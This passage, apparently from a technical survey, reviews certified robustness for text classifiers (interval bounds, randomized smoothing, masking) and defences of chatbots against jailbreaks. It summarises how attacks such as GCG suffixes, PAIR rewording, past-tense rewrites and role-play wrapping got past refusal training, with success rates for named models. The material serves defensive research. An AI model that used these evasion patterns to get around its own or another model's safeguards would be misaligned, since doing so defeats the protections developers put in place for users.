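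Training can also tighten the bound by moving the word vectors so that a box fits each group of synonyms more closely. Jia and colleagues passed pretrained vectors through a trainable layer and drew the boxes around the results. When they left out this layer or drew the boxes before it, they could certify at most 52.2% of reviews, on a task with two labels. They also started with tiny boxes and enlarged them over the first 20 to 40 passes through the IMDB data. Starting at full size lowered certified accuracy by 5 points for a convolutional network (CNN) and by 22 points for a bag-of-words model, which averages the word vectors.

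### Certified training compared with random copies

Jia and colleagues compared certified training with augmentation against an attacker who could replace every word, which made the attack space larger than Ivgi and Berant's. Each word had up to eight substitutes, taken from word vectors that keep antonyms apart, and a language model ruled out substitutions that made the text much less likely. The median IMDB review had $10^{31}$ variants, and the most for any review was $10^{271}$. For augmentation, they drew four variants of each training text uniformly at random.

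They tested on IMDB and SNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. The attack was a genetic algorithm that kept 60 altered texts and changed and combined them over 40 rounds. In the table, the first figure in each cell is accuracy under this attack, an upper bound on robust accuracy. The second is certified accuracy, a lower bound.

| Task and model | Ordinary training | Four random copies | Certified training |
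|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| IMDB, CNN | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| IMDB, recurrent network | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5% / 2.3% | 68.5% / 7.7% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention model | 40.3% / 1.4% | 70.8% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

On IMDB, training on random copies gave 41% to 45% of the improvement that certified training gave. Jia and colleagues tried from 1 to 64 copies per review for the CNN, but none of the augmented models came close to certified training's accuracy under attack.

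On SNLI, random copies produced 81% to 91% of the improvement. The attacker there could change only one of the two sentences, and small effects add up less in a short sentence. Suppose each replaced word moves the score by 1, up or down. In a review with 100 replaceable words, random replacements mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 10, but an attacker who always picks the harmful direction can move it by 100. In a sentence with six replaceable words, those figures are about 2.4 and 6. Random copies of a short sentence therefore come much closer to the attacker's effect.

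The number of words changed in successful attacks fits this explanation. Against the certified CNN on IMDB, the genetic attack either succeeded after changing a few words or failed altogether, while the augmented model still made errors that took many changes to cause. The certified model's remaining errors were also mostly on reviews it had been unsure about before the attack. It had given the correct label a probability above 70% in only 14% of its errors, compared with 87% of the augmented model's errors.

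The augmented models' certified accuracy is close to zero, but this is weak evidence that they are fragile. The augmented CNN's robust accuracy on IMDB lies somewhere between its certified accuracy of 0.3% and its accuracy under attack of 35.2%. The lower figure may reflect loose bounds, because augmentation, unlike certified training, does not train a model to keep its intervals narrow. Certified training made the boxes around synonyms narrower than they were with the pretrained vectors for 78% of words, compared with 55% for ordinary training. Accuracy under attack is the fairer comparison, and by that measure the augmented CNN still trails the one with certified training by 40 points.

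*Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) describes parallel work on certifying models against synonym and character substitutions. Its starting region fits the allowed words more tightly than a box. On SST and AG News, its certified models had the highest accuracy when the researchers checked every allowed combination of substitutions. These checks also exposed weaknesses in adversarially trained models.

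### What the guarantee costs

Certified training reduced the CNN's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81%, and the bag-of-words model's accuracy on SNLI from 83% to 79%. The certified CNN reached only 86% on its training reviews, and making the network wider or deeper did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might recover some of the lost accuracy.

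Training with interval bounds took two to four times as long per pass through the data as ordinary training. Augmentation that adds four copies of every text means processing five times as much text per pass, so it had no clear speed advantage. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took over three hours on the same reviews.

Jia and colleagues did not compare certified training with adversarial training, which they considered too slow. Ivgi and Berant later used online search for adversarial training with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy, but their attacker could change far fewer words, and they did not prove that the model was robust.

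### Why the bounds loosen in transformers

The models that Jia and colleagues certified were small even by 2019 standards. IBP works badly on deep networks because it treats each layer's inputs as if they could vary independently. For example, if $x$ lies between 0 and 1, then $x - x$ is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. Each layer adds errors of this kind and passes wider intervals to the next. Attention, the main component of transformers such as BERT, makes the problem worse by multiplying values that all depend on the same words.

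In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how depth affects small transformers trained on Yelp reviews. They calculated how far one word's vector could move in any direction with the label guaranteed to stay the same. They also looked for the nearest real word that did change the label. The table shows average distances for ten test sentences.

| Layers | Certified by IBP | Certified by linear bounds | Nearest word that changes the label |
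|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | $7.1 \times 10^{-10}$ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The IBP distance shrank by a factor of about 1,400 with the second layer and 300 with the third, while the distance to the nearest harmful word hardly changed. The models became harder to certify, but there was no sign that they were easier to attack. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) tried IBP on BERT and found the intervals too wide to give any usable result. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) still treats the loosening of the bounds with depth as inherent to the method.

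Shi and colleagues proposed the linear bounds in the table as a remedy. Each value in the network gets an upper and a lower limit that are linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers, so the limits on $x - x$ cancel to zero. These bounds also loosen with depth, but far more slowly than interval bounds. Even so, Shi and colleagues considered BERT too hard to certify tightly.

Later work has mostly tightened individual steps. *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) does so for softmax. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) improved the bound on products inside attention in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*. If $q$ and $k$ both lie between 0 and 1, then $qk$ is at most $q$ and at most $k$. Shi and colleagues always used the same one of these two limits. Any weighted average of them is also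 valid, so Liu and colleagues searched for the weights that give the tightest final bound. On six-layer transformers, the search certified distances up to 3.6 times as large but took about 85 times as long. Their tests moved only one word at a time.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tracked products exactly where they could and moved all the words at once. They certified the output of BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, for 95% of test sentences. For GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters, they certified the predicted next word on 20 of 50 prompts. But they moved each word only 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other word or word piece, so the certified regions contain no real substitution. The whole-model results also rely on a sampled estimate of one error term, multiplied by a safety factor, which is weaker than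 a proof.

Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, showed that the box causes part of the difficulty. Finding the exact worst case for a single attention head is NP-hard when the vectors vary within boxes, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP, but the problem can be solved efficiently when each word has a list of synonyms instead. Because a head's output is a weighted average with one term per word, the program can fix the attending word and then choose the most harmful synonym at every other position separately. For 20 words with nine options each, this takes about 1,600 comparisons between words instead of checking $10^{19}$ texts.

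This shortcut works for one head in the first layer. In later layers, the vector at each position depends on every word in the text, so there are too many possible vectors to list. For the general case, Ataei derived bounds that treat the steps inside a head together instead of adding up a separate worst case for each. On GPT-2's attention heads, these bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than linear bounds.

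Another approach limits how fast the output can change as the word vectors move. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) bounds the first derivatives. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) added bounds on second derivatives in *S-GBT* and reported "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% for a CNN that sorts questions by topic. That figure is the share of correctly classified questions that the CNN still classified correctly under the PSO attack, so it is an upper bound on robustness, not a proof of it. The CNN classified only 63.3% of questions correctly before the attack, so it classified about 57% of all questions correctly under attack.

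### Changes outside the synonym sets

A certificate covers exactly the substitutions that the developer listed. For the models that Jia and colleagues trained, the guarantee does not cover an attacker who adds or deletes a word, misspells one, rewrites the sentence or takes a synonym from another dictionary. The model may still resist such an attack, but the certificate is no evidence that it will. Jia and colleagues thought IBP could in principle handle typos, though typos give the attacker more options per word.

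The attacker could not change words that had no listed synonyms, so a model could earn certificates by relying on those words. To discourage this, Jia and colleagues deleted every word in the IMDB reviews that was outside the vocabulary of their synonym source.

The substitution list can also be too broad. In the published sample attacks, the genetic algorithm replaced "worst" with "toughest" and "bad" with "wicked". A certified model has to give the same label after such replacements, whether or not a reader would, and this requirement may account for part of the lost accuracy.

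Jia and colleagues left open whether IBP could give useful bounds for models that generate text, such as translation systems. Chatbot developers face a problem before they can compute any bounds, because the possible attacks have no natural limit and so there is no list of variants for the bounds to cover.

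## Voting over noisy copies of the input

Interval bounds loosen because they follow an input through every layer of a network. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size. It classifies many noisy copies of an input, returns the most common label, and uses the vote shares to calculate how far an attacker would have to move the input to change the result. Training on Gaussian noise gave image classifiers only modest protection, but also adding that kind of noise at test time makes a guarantee possible.

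### From vote shares to a guaranteed distance

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the guarantee for Gaussian noise on images, improving on two looser ones. The method starts from any trained classifier, which they call the base classifier:

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each.
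2. Run the base classifier on every copy and count the labels.
3. Return the label with the most votes, or abstain if the top two are too close to separate.
4. To get a guarantee, use the counts to find a lower bound $p_A$ on the winning label's true share of the vote and an upper bound $p_B$ on the share of any other label.

The winner then stays the same for every change to the image shorter than

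$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two values of $\Phi^{-1}$ are 2.326 and −2.326, so $R = 0.25 \times 4.652 \approx 1.16$.

When an attacker shifts an image, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. The defender knows only that the base classifier picked label A on 99% of the original cloud. Cohen and colleagues proved that, of all classifiers with that record, the one that loses the most votes after the shift is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to the shift. Its share of votes for A falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - s/\sigma)$, where $s$ is the length of the shift, and every other classifier with that record keeps at least that share. In the example, the share is 91% after a shift of 0.5, 63% after a shift of 1, and 50% after a shift of 1.16.

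With two labels, the radius is given by the same noise-to-distance formula used earlier for linear classifiers. That formula gave the distance to the nearest error only if the boundary was flat, but the radius is guaranteed for the vote over any base classifier, however curved its boundary. The guarantee does not cover the base classifier on its own, and a much smaller change may still fool it.

### Why the base classifier trains on noise

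The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 numbers, so noise at $\sigma = 0.5$ has a length of about 194, while the radius in the example is 1.16. A classifier trained only on clean photographs may label such noisy copies badly, which would make the vote useless. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base classifier with Gaussian augmentation at the same $\sigma$.

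Augmentation works well here because the base classifier only needs to be accurate on inputs with random noise. The vote turns that average accuracy into a guarantee against changes chosen by an attacker. But very noisy photographs are hard to classify accurately, and stronger noise lowers accuracy even without an attack. The table shows results for ImageNet, where random guessing would score 0.1%.

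| Certified radius | Noise level $\sigma$ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

A radius of 1.0 is small. It lets an attacker change 1,000 pixels by 8 each on a scale of 0 to 255, or 100 pixels by 25 each.

Certifying one photograph took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds on a graphics card, with up to a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius, because even if all 100,000 get the same label, $p_A$ is only known to be at least about 99.993%, which caps the radius at about $3.8\sigma$. Predicting a label without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65%, but the system abstained on 12% of images. An attacker who can't change the winning label may still make the vote close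 enough to force an abstention.

### Adding a search to the noise

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) combined noise augmentation with adversarial training in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. At each training step, they searched for the small change to the image that would most damage the vote, added noise to the changed image, and trained on the noisy copies. They then certified the finished model with Cohen and colleagues' method, so the guarantee holds even if the search missed worse changes.

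The search has to target the average prediction over noisy copies. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy of an altered image and 0.0001 on another, but 0.4 on both copies of a second altered image. The first image has the higher average loss, 4.7 against 0.9, because the model is confidently wrong on one copy. But the second image lowers the average probability of the correct label further, to 0.40 against 0.45. Cohen and colleagues had found that attacks maximising the average loss were ineffective. Salman and colleagues instead lowered the average probability of the correct label.

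| Training of the base classifier | ImageNet, radius 0.5 | ImageNet, radius 2.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise only | 49% | 19% | 61% | 22% |
| Noise around searched changes | 56% | 28% | 73% | 38% |

Ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gave noticeably lower certified accuracy than this method. Noise augmentation is thus enough to make smoothing work, but a search during training adds 7 to 16 points in these tests.

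### Random synonyms

Text has no direct equivalent of a short step in any direction, so smoothing a text classifier requires a different kind of noise. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) uses random synonyms. It makes each copy of a text by replacing every word with a random pick from that word's replacement set, which can include the word itself. If an attacker changes "great" to "superb", its replacements come from the set for "superb" instead. The more the two sets overlap, the less the vote can change.

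Let $q_i$ be the smallest share of word $i$'s replacement set that also appears in the set of one of its synonyms. An attacker who changes $r$ words can move any label's share of the vote by at most

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{r} q_i,$$

taking the $r$ words with the least overlap. If ten words each have $q_i = 0.98$, the limit is $1 - 0.98^{10} \approx 18$ points. A label that leads by 70% to 30% is safe, because its lead of 40 points is more than twice the limit. With fifty such words, the limit is 64 points and no lead is large enough.

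Ye and colleagues nevertheless certified texts in which the attacker could change every word. This was possible because many words share the same replacement set. A word's set contains the words linked to it by a chain of synonyms, up to the 100 nearest. If the whole chain has fewer than 100 words, they all share one set, and swapping one for another doesn't affect the vote. Jia and colleagues had rejected using one vector for all the words in a chain because one chain was far too long. The cap of 100 avoids merging such a chain into one set, but the sets of its words then overlap only partly.

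SAFER trains its base classifier on random copies from the same sets, which is synonym augmentation with fresh copies at every step. On IMDB film reviews, it reached a certified accuracy of 87.35% with BERT, which is too deep for useful interval bounds. TextFooler cut the accuracy of undefended BERT from 91% to 20.1%. On Amazon reviews, SAFER's certified accuracy was only 24.9%, although interval bounds did worse at 14.0%.

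Larger replacement sets make the vote harder to move but lower the accuracy of the base classifier. With a small convolutional network on IMDB, the best certified accuracy came from sets of up to 100 words:

| Largest replacement set | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without attack | 88.5% | 88.5% | 88.1% | 84.8% | 67.5% |
| Certified accuracy | 65.6% | 77.3% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 65.1% |

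All these certificates assume that the attacker uses the developer's synonym list. When Li and colleagues gave the attacker a different list, SAFER lost more than half of its benefit on AG News.

### Random masks

In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) needed no list because they hid words instead of replacing them. Each copy keeps a random selection of words and masks the rest, and a base classifier trained on masked texts labels what remains. Masking a word that the attacker changed hides the change, whether it was a rare synonym or a misspelling.

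Suppose that a text has $h$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and the attacker has changed $d$. The probability that a copy contains at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\bigg/\binom{h}{k}.$$

If each copy keeps 10 of a text's 100 words and the attacker changes 3 words, the probability that a copy contains a changed word is $1 - \frac{90 \times 89 \times 88}{100 \times 99 \times 98} \approx 0.27$. The other 73% of copies are identical to copies of the original text, so the attacker can influence at most 27% of the votes. A label with more than 77% of the votes on the original text is certain to keep its majority.

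Zeng and colleagues use a less demanding condition. Some of the copies that include a changed word would have voted for another label anyway, so the correct label can lose at most $\beta\Delta$, where $\beta$ is its share of the vote among those copies before the change. They estimated $\beta$ by picking the changed positions at random and found it very close to the label's overall share. In the example, using the overall share as $\beta$ lowers the required vote from 77% to 69%.

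But an attacker doesn't pick positions at random. In a review whose only emotional word is "love", nearly every copy that includes it may get the right label, so $\beta$ would be close to 1 for an attack on that word. The published figures are therefore better read as estimates than as strict lower bounds on robust accuracy.

By this estimate, over half of the AG News articles kept their correct label under any change to five words with 90% of the text masked in each copy. Accuracy without an attack was 91.1%, compared with 96.2% at 40% masking. On the short film-review passages of SST-2, half the texts kept their correct label under changes to two words, but this required masking at least 70%, which lowered accuracy from 92.4% to 83.3%. A review's sentiment often depends on a few words, and heavy masking removes them from most copies. At 90% masking, training on SST-2 failed.

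Zeng and colleagues also ran TextFooler against the complete system on AG News. Accuracy was 15.8% without a defence and 23.7% with searched augmentation. It rose to 42.7% when the system averaged its scores over 100 masked copies, and to 55.1% when it counted votes instead. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that counting votes can mislead attacks that follow small changes in the scores, so part of the gain from voting over averaging may come from making texts that fool the system harder to find. *RobustMask* (2025) extends random masking to models that rank documents.

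### Insertion, deletion and reordering

The certificates for SAFER and for masking assume that the altered text has as many words as the original. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, extended smoothing to four operations that closely match those of EDA: replacing words with synonyms, reordering, inserting and deleting them. Each operation has its own noise, and the base classifier trains on the same noise:

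- For synonyms, the program picks closer synonyms more often than distant ones.
- For reordering, it shuffles words within groups, or across the whole text.
- For insertion, it shuffles the text and adds Gaussian noise to the word vectors.
- For deletion, it shuffles the text and blanks each word with a probability of 30% to 70%.

This noise is much stronger than EDA, which changes 5% to 10% of the words. Strong noise can also be hard to train on. With the strongest Gaussian noise on IMDB, a two-label task, BERT reached only 50% accuracy. It reached 84% when Zhang and colleagues started from a model already trained on weak noise.

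Shuffling helps explain why reordering is the easiest change to resist. If every copy has its words in a completely random order, the attacker's word order has no effect on the vote. The classifier can then no longer use word order, but it can mostly sort news articles or reviews without it.

Zhang and colleagues report an average certified accuracy of 90.2%, using the best result for each combination of operation, dataset and model, against 91.2% for ordinary models without an attack. They give no radius for the certified average, and certified accuracy falls as the radius grows, so the average doesn't establish how many edits the models can withstand. For deletion, the radius is easy to interpret, since a radius of 2 covers the removal of any two words. For insertion, it is a distance between word vectors. With BERT, a radius of 2 covers about 53% of insertions drawn at random from a word's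 five nearest neighbours and about 11% of those drawn from the nearest fifty, and an attacker would choose from the insertions it doesn't cover.

Zhang and colleagues also collected texts that had fooled ordinary models. On average, their smoothed models gave a certified correct label to between 77% and 88% of those texts, depending on the attack. This test was static because the attacks had targeted different models.

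### SmoothLLM

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted the vote to chatbots. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes $q$ percent of the characters in each copy, and collects the model's answer to each. A judge labels each answer as jailbroken or safe, and the program returns one of the answers from the majority side. The model gets no extra training, so its tolerance of typos has to come from its earlier training.

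The defence works well against GCG because the strings that GCG adds to a request are fragile. In tests, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open chatbot from 2023, and on 52% of requests to Llama 2. Replacing 10% of the characters in each of two copies cut these rates to 13.9% and 3.1%. With more than six copies, both rates fell below 1%.

Voting should also help against attacks that rely on a rare lucky success, such as the repeated random alterations Hughes and colleagues used. Suppose each altered copy of a request independently has a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer. SmoothLLM with ten copies would then return a harmful answer only if at least six copies drew one, which would happen about once in five billion requests. Real copies of one request are unlikely to be independent, so the actual protection would be weaker.

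SmoothLLM was less effective against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewords a harmful request. A persuasive rewording still means the same thing after a few typos. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only by half on Vicuna and GPT-4.

### The assumption behind SmoothLLM's guarantee

Robey and colleagues derive a guarantee by assuming that an attack string is *k-unstable*, meaning that it fails if at least $k$ of its characters change and succeeds otherwise. If $\alpha$ is the probability that a random copy changes at least $k$ characters of the string, the final answer is safe with probability

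$$\Pr\left[B \ge \tfrac{N}{2}\right], \qquad B \sim \text{Binomial}(N, \alpha).$$

Here $B$ is the number of copies that block the attack, so the expression gives the chance that at least half of the copies block it. For Llama 2, the attacked prompts averaged 168 characters, 95 of them in the attack string. Changing 10% of the characters alters 16, about nine of which fall in the string. If $k = 8$, then $\alpha$ is roughly 0.8, and ten copies give a safe answer about 99% of the time. But voting amplifies whichever outcome is more common. If $\alpha$ were 0.4, ten copies would give a safe answer 37% of the time, and a hundred copies only 3%.

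Cohen and colleagues' guarantee covers every change below a given length and makes no assumption about the base classifier. SmoothLLM's guarantee covers only attack strings that are fragile in the assumed way, and an attacker can look for strings that aren't. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates SmoothLLM's guarantee with the same assumption.

*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. The success rate of attacks fell exponentially as more characters were changed, but levelled off above zero. One fitted curve for Llama 2 still gives a success rate of about 10% after ten changed characters. PAIR's success rate fell more slowly than GCG's and levelled off higher.

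They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, under which an attack string may still succeed with probability up to $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more of its characters change. This gives

$$\alpha \;\ge\; (1-\varepsilon)\,\Pr[\text{at least } k \text{ characters of the string change}].$$

In one worked case, a company accepts an attack success rate of $\varepsilon = 0.05$ for GCG attacks on Llama 2 and wants a safe answer at least 95% of the time. The fitted success rate after $k$ character changes is $0.292e^{-0.376k} + 0.013$, which drops below 0.05 at $k = 6$. With a 240-character prompt, a 100-character attack string and 10% of characters changed, at least six changes fall in the attack string about 97% of the time. So $\alpha$ is at least about 0.93, and a vote over ten copies is almost certain to be safe according to the formula.

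That conclusion assumes that all attack strings are equally fragile. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate $\varepsilon$ from a success rate averaged over many strings, but the formula applies to one string at a time. Suppose 5% of strings survive almost any change of characters and the rest always fail. The average success rate would be 5%, as in the worked case, but those strings would still succeed after the vote however many copies the developer used, and an attacker who found one could keep using it. The fitted curves also apply only to particular combinations of model and attack, and both models had 7 billion parameters.

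### Adaptive tests and costs

Robey and colleagues tested SmoothLLM against an adaptive version of GCG. GCG needs gradients, which it can't compute through random character changes, so they built a substitute for SmoothLLM that adds noise to the model's representation of the text. They ran GCG against the substitute and then tried the resulting strings on SmoothLLM. The strings were no stronger than ones made for an undefended model.

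This is weak evidence that SmoothLLM resists adaptive attackers, because the search never used feedback from SmoothLLM itself, and a poor substitute would have produced the same result. Nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed adaptive tests by their own developers. Kumarappan and Mehrotra's guarantee doesn't establish resistance to adaptive attackers either, since their threat model excludes an attacker who adjusts the string in response to the altered copies.

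SmoothLLM multiplies the number of model queries by $N$, typically up to 20. Robey and colleagues compare this favourably with the 256,000 queries that GCG needs to make one attack string. But an attacker runs those queries only once per string, while the developer must run the extra copies for every prompt, including harmless ones.

Typos also make answers worse. With 5% of characters changed and 20 copies, accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. To avoid this loss, Robey and colleagues tried a variant that answers the original prompt unless nearly every copy is jailbroken. It restored performance on an instruction-following test, and they report similar robustness. But as they describe the rule, if an attack string works on the original prompt and fails in most copies, the model would still answer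 the original prompt with the attack intact.

### Paraphrasing the input

A developer can also have a language model paraphrase each prompt and answer the paraphrase. This takes at least one extra model call and should disrupt strings like GCG's, because a fluent paraphrase is unlikely to reproduce a run of nonsense characters. Robey and colleagues suggest replacing typos with paraphrases, which might harm answer quality less.

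*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) develops this idea into a voting method called SemanticSmooth. The method transforms a prompt in several ways that preserve its meaning, such as paraphrasing, and combines the model's answers. A small trained network chooses which transformations to use. In tests with three models and three attacks, SemanticSmooth balanced robustness and ordinary performance better than the other defences tested.

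A vote over paraphrases has no equivalent of the radius for Gaussian noise or the overlap between synonym sets. Computing one would require knowing how much the distribution of paraphrases can change when an attacker rewrites the prompt. The attacker can rewrite it in any way that keeps the harmful goal. A faithful paraphrase also keeps that goal, along with any persuasive story around it. An attacker who knows about the defence can run a similar paraphrasing model and keep the requests that still work after rewording.

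## Training language models on rewritten requests

Developers can add reworded requests to safety training, the stage at which a chatbot learns to refuse harmful requests. Unlike paraphrasing each prompt at test time, this changes the model itself. No dataset can contain every wording of a request, so the model has to generalise from the few it sees, and this generalisation has failed on some very simple rewordings.

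### Requests in the past tense

In 2024, language models often answered harmful requests that were rewritten as questions about the past. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite 100 harmful requests this way, up to 20 times each. They counted an attack on a request as successful if GPT-4 judged the answer to any version harmful. They then repeated the test with the future tense.

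| Model | Plain request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The extra tries explain only part of the increase, since a single past-tense version of each request already succeeded 57% of the time on GPT-4o. The 20-try rate on GPT-4o also depended on the judge, and was 65% and 73% under two other judges.

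R2D2 did worst even though its developers had used adversarial training against GCG. A comparison of two OpenAI models fits the same pattern. GCG strings made for Vicuna and past-tense rewrites each succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to the same judge. On the newer GPT-4o, the strings succeeded 1% of the time and the rewrites 65%. Newer models had apparently become resistant to a known attack but not to an easier one. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, did little better. Past-tense rewrites succeeded on 78% of requests to o1-preview, though many of the answers would have been less useful to an attacker.

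The weakness remained in late 2025. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports that past-tense requests succeeded 84.4% of the time and that the future tense made models safer. In one comparison, models gave safe answers to 45.8% of present-tense requests, 15.8% of past-tense ones and 60.0% of future-tense ones. But more than half of the present-tense requests already succeeded, so tense accounts for much less of the failure than it did in 2024.

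### Adding the past tense to the training data

Andriushchenko and Flammarion then tried to fix this with a simple form of paraphrase augmentation. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They also mixed in varying amounts of ordinary conversation to stop the model from refusing everything. They measured unnecessary refusals with 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones.

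| Share of refusals in the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

Training on a few hundred rewritten requests therefore stopped the past-tense attack almost completely, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests. The mildest version, which mixed the 394 refusals with about 19,300 ordinary conversations, seems like a good tradeoff. It cut the attack's success rate by two thirds and raised wrong refusals by three percentage points.

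The test requests were new, but they had been put into the past tense by the same program that rewrote the training requests. The result is similar to that of Ribeiro and colleagues, who also found that augmentation worked well with fixed replacement rules. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not test the retrained model on other rewordings, so the experiment gives no evidence on whether the model had learned to recognise harmful requests in general or only those in the past tense.

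### Rewordings without a pattern

Most rewordings don't follow a rule as simple as a change of tense. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) tested two broader kinds, with up to 1,000 questions for each of 100 harmful requests. In the first, a language model simply paraphrased the request. In the second, a model wrote natural-sounding questions guided by the content of a harmful answer. Neither method used feedback from the model under attack.

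| Model | Plain paraphrases | Answer-guided questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 66% | 93% |
| GPT-4 | 41% | 82% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 36% | 82% |

In this table, a question counted as a success if it drew a harmful answer at least three times out of four. A separate test on GPT-4o used one answer per question, with randomness turned off, and the success rates were 67% for paraphrases and 89% for answer-guided questions. GPT-4o refused all the original requests in that setting, and sending each one 100 times with some randomness drew harmful answers to only 3% of them, so the higher rates came from the new wording. The judge compared each answer with the new question rather than the original request, so some successes may not have served the original goal.

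Only about 2.2% of the paraphrases worked on GPT-4o, but at least one paraphrase worked for 67% of the requests. A developer who checked a handful of paraphrases per request would probably have concluded that the model was safe.

The same figure suggests a problem with augmenting training data by random paraphrasing. If GPT-4o already handles about 98 of every 100 paraphrases safely, it has nothing to learn from most of them. Finding the ones it handles unsafely means running the model on each candidate, which is a form of search.

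Answer-guided questions also got past defences that depend on attacks being fragile. On GPT-3.5, SmoothLLM cut the success rate of GCG from 47% to 0% and that of PAIR from 71% to 5%, but it cut the rate for answer-guided questions only from 95% to 82%. Replacing words with synonyms, another such defence, cut it to 84%.

### Using the model's own answer as the label

Many jailbreaks keep the harmful request and wrap other text around it, such as a role-play scenario. If a model refuses the plain request, its refusal can serve as the label for the wrapped one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained several Google models in this way:

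1. Take a harmful request $x$ and add wrapping text to make $x'$.
2. Run the model on both.
3. Keep the pair if the model refuses $x$ but answers $x'$.
4. Fine-tune the model to give its own answer to $x$, call it $y$, when it receives $x'$.

The training loss is the usual one for fine-tuning,

$$-\log p_\theta(y \mid x'), \qquad y \sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x),$$

where $\theta_0$ are the weights before this training and $\theta$ the weights during it. The method is close to data augmentation, except that the label comes from the current model, so nobody has to write refusals or rewrite them when the company's policy changes. It also goes beyond random augmentation, because step 3 keeps only alterations that cause a failure. That filter left between 830 and 1,330 training pairs, depending on the model.

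Irpan and colleagues also trained the model to reduce the squared distance between its activations (the numbers it computes at each layer) on the plain and wrapped requests, but only over the text that both requests end with. A third version used ordinary fine-tuning on answers from the previous generation of the model. The table shows attack success on two sets of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest, and the share of harmless requests answered in two other sets, XSTest and WildJailbreak. The model is Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning turned off.

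| Training | ClearHarm | WildguardTest | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| Match its own answers | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| Match its internal state | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| Match an older model's answers | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

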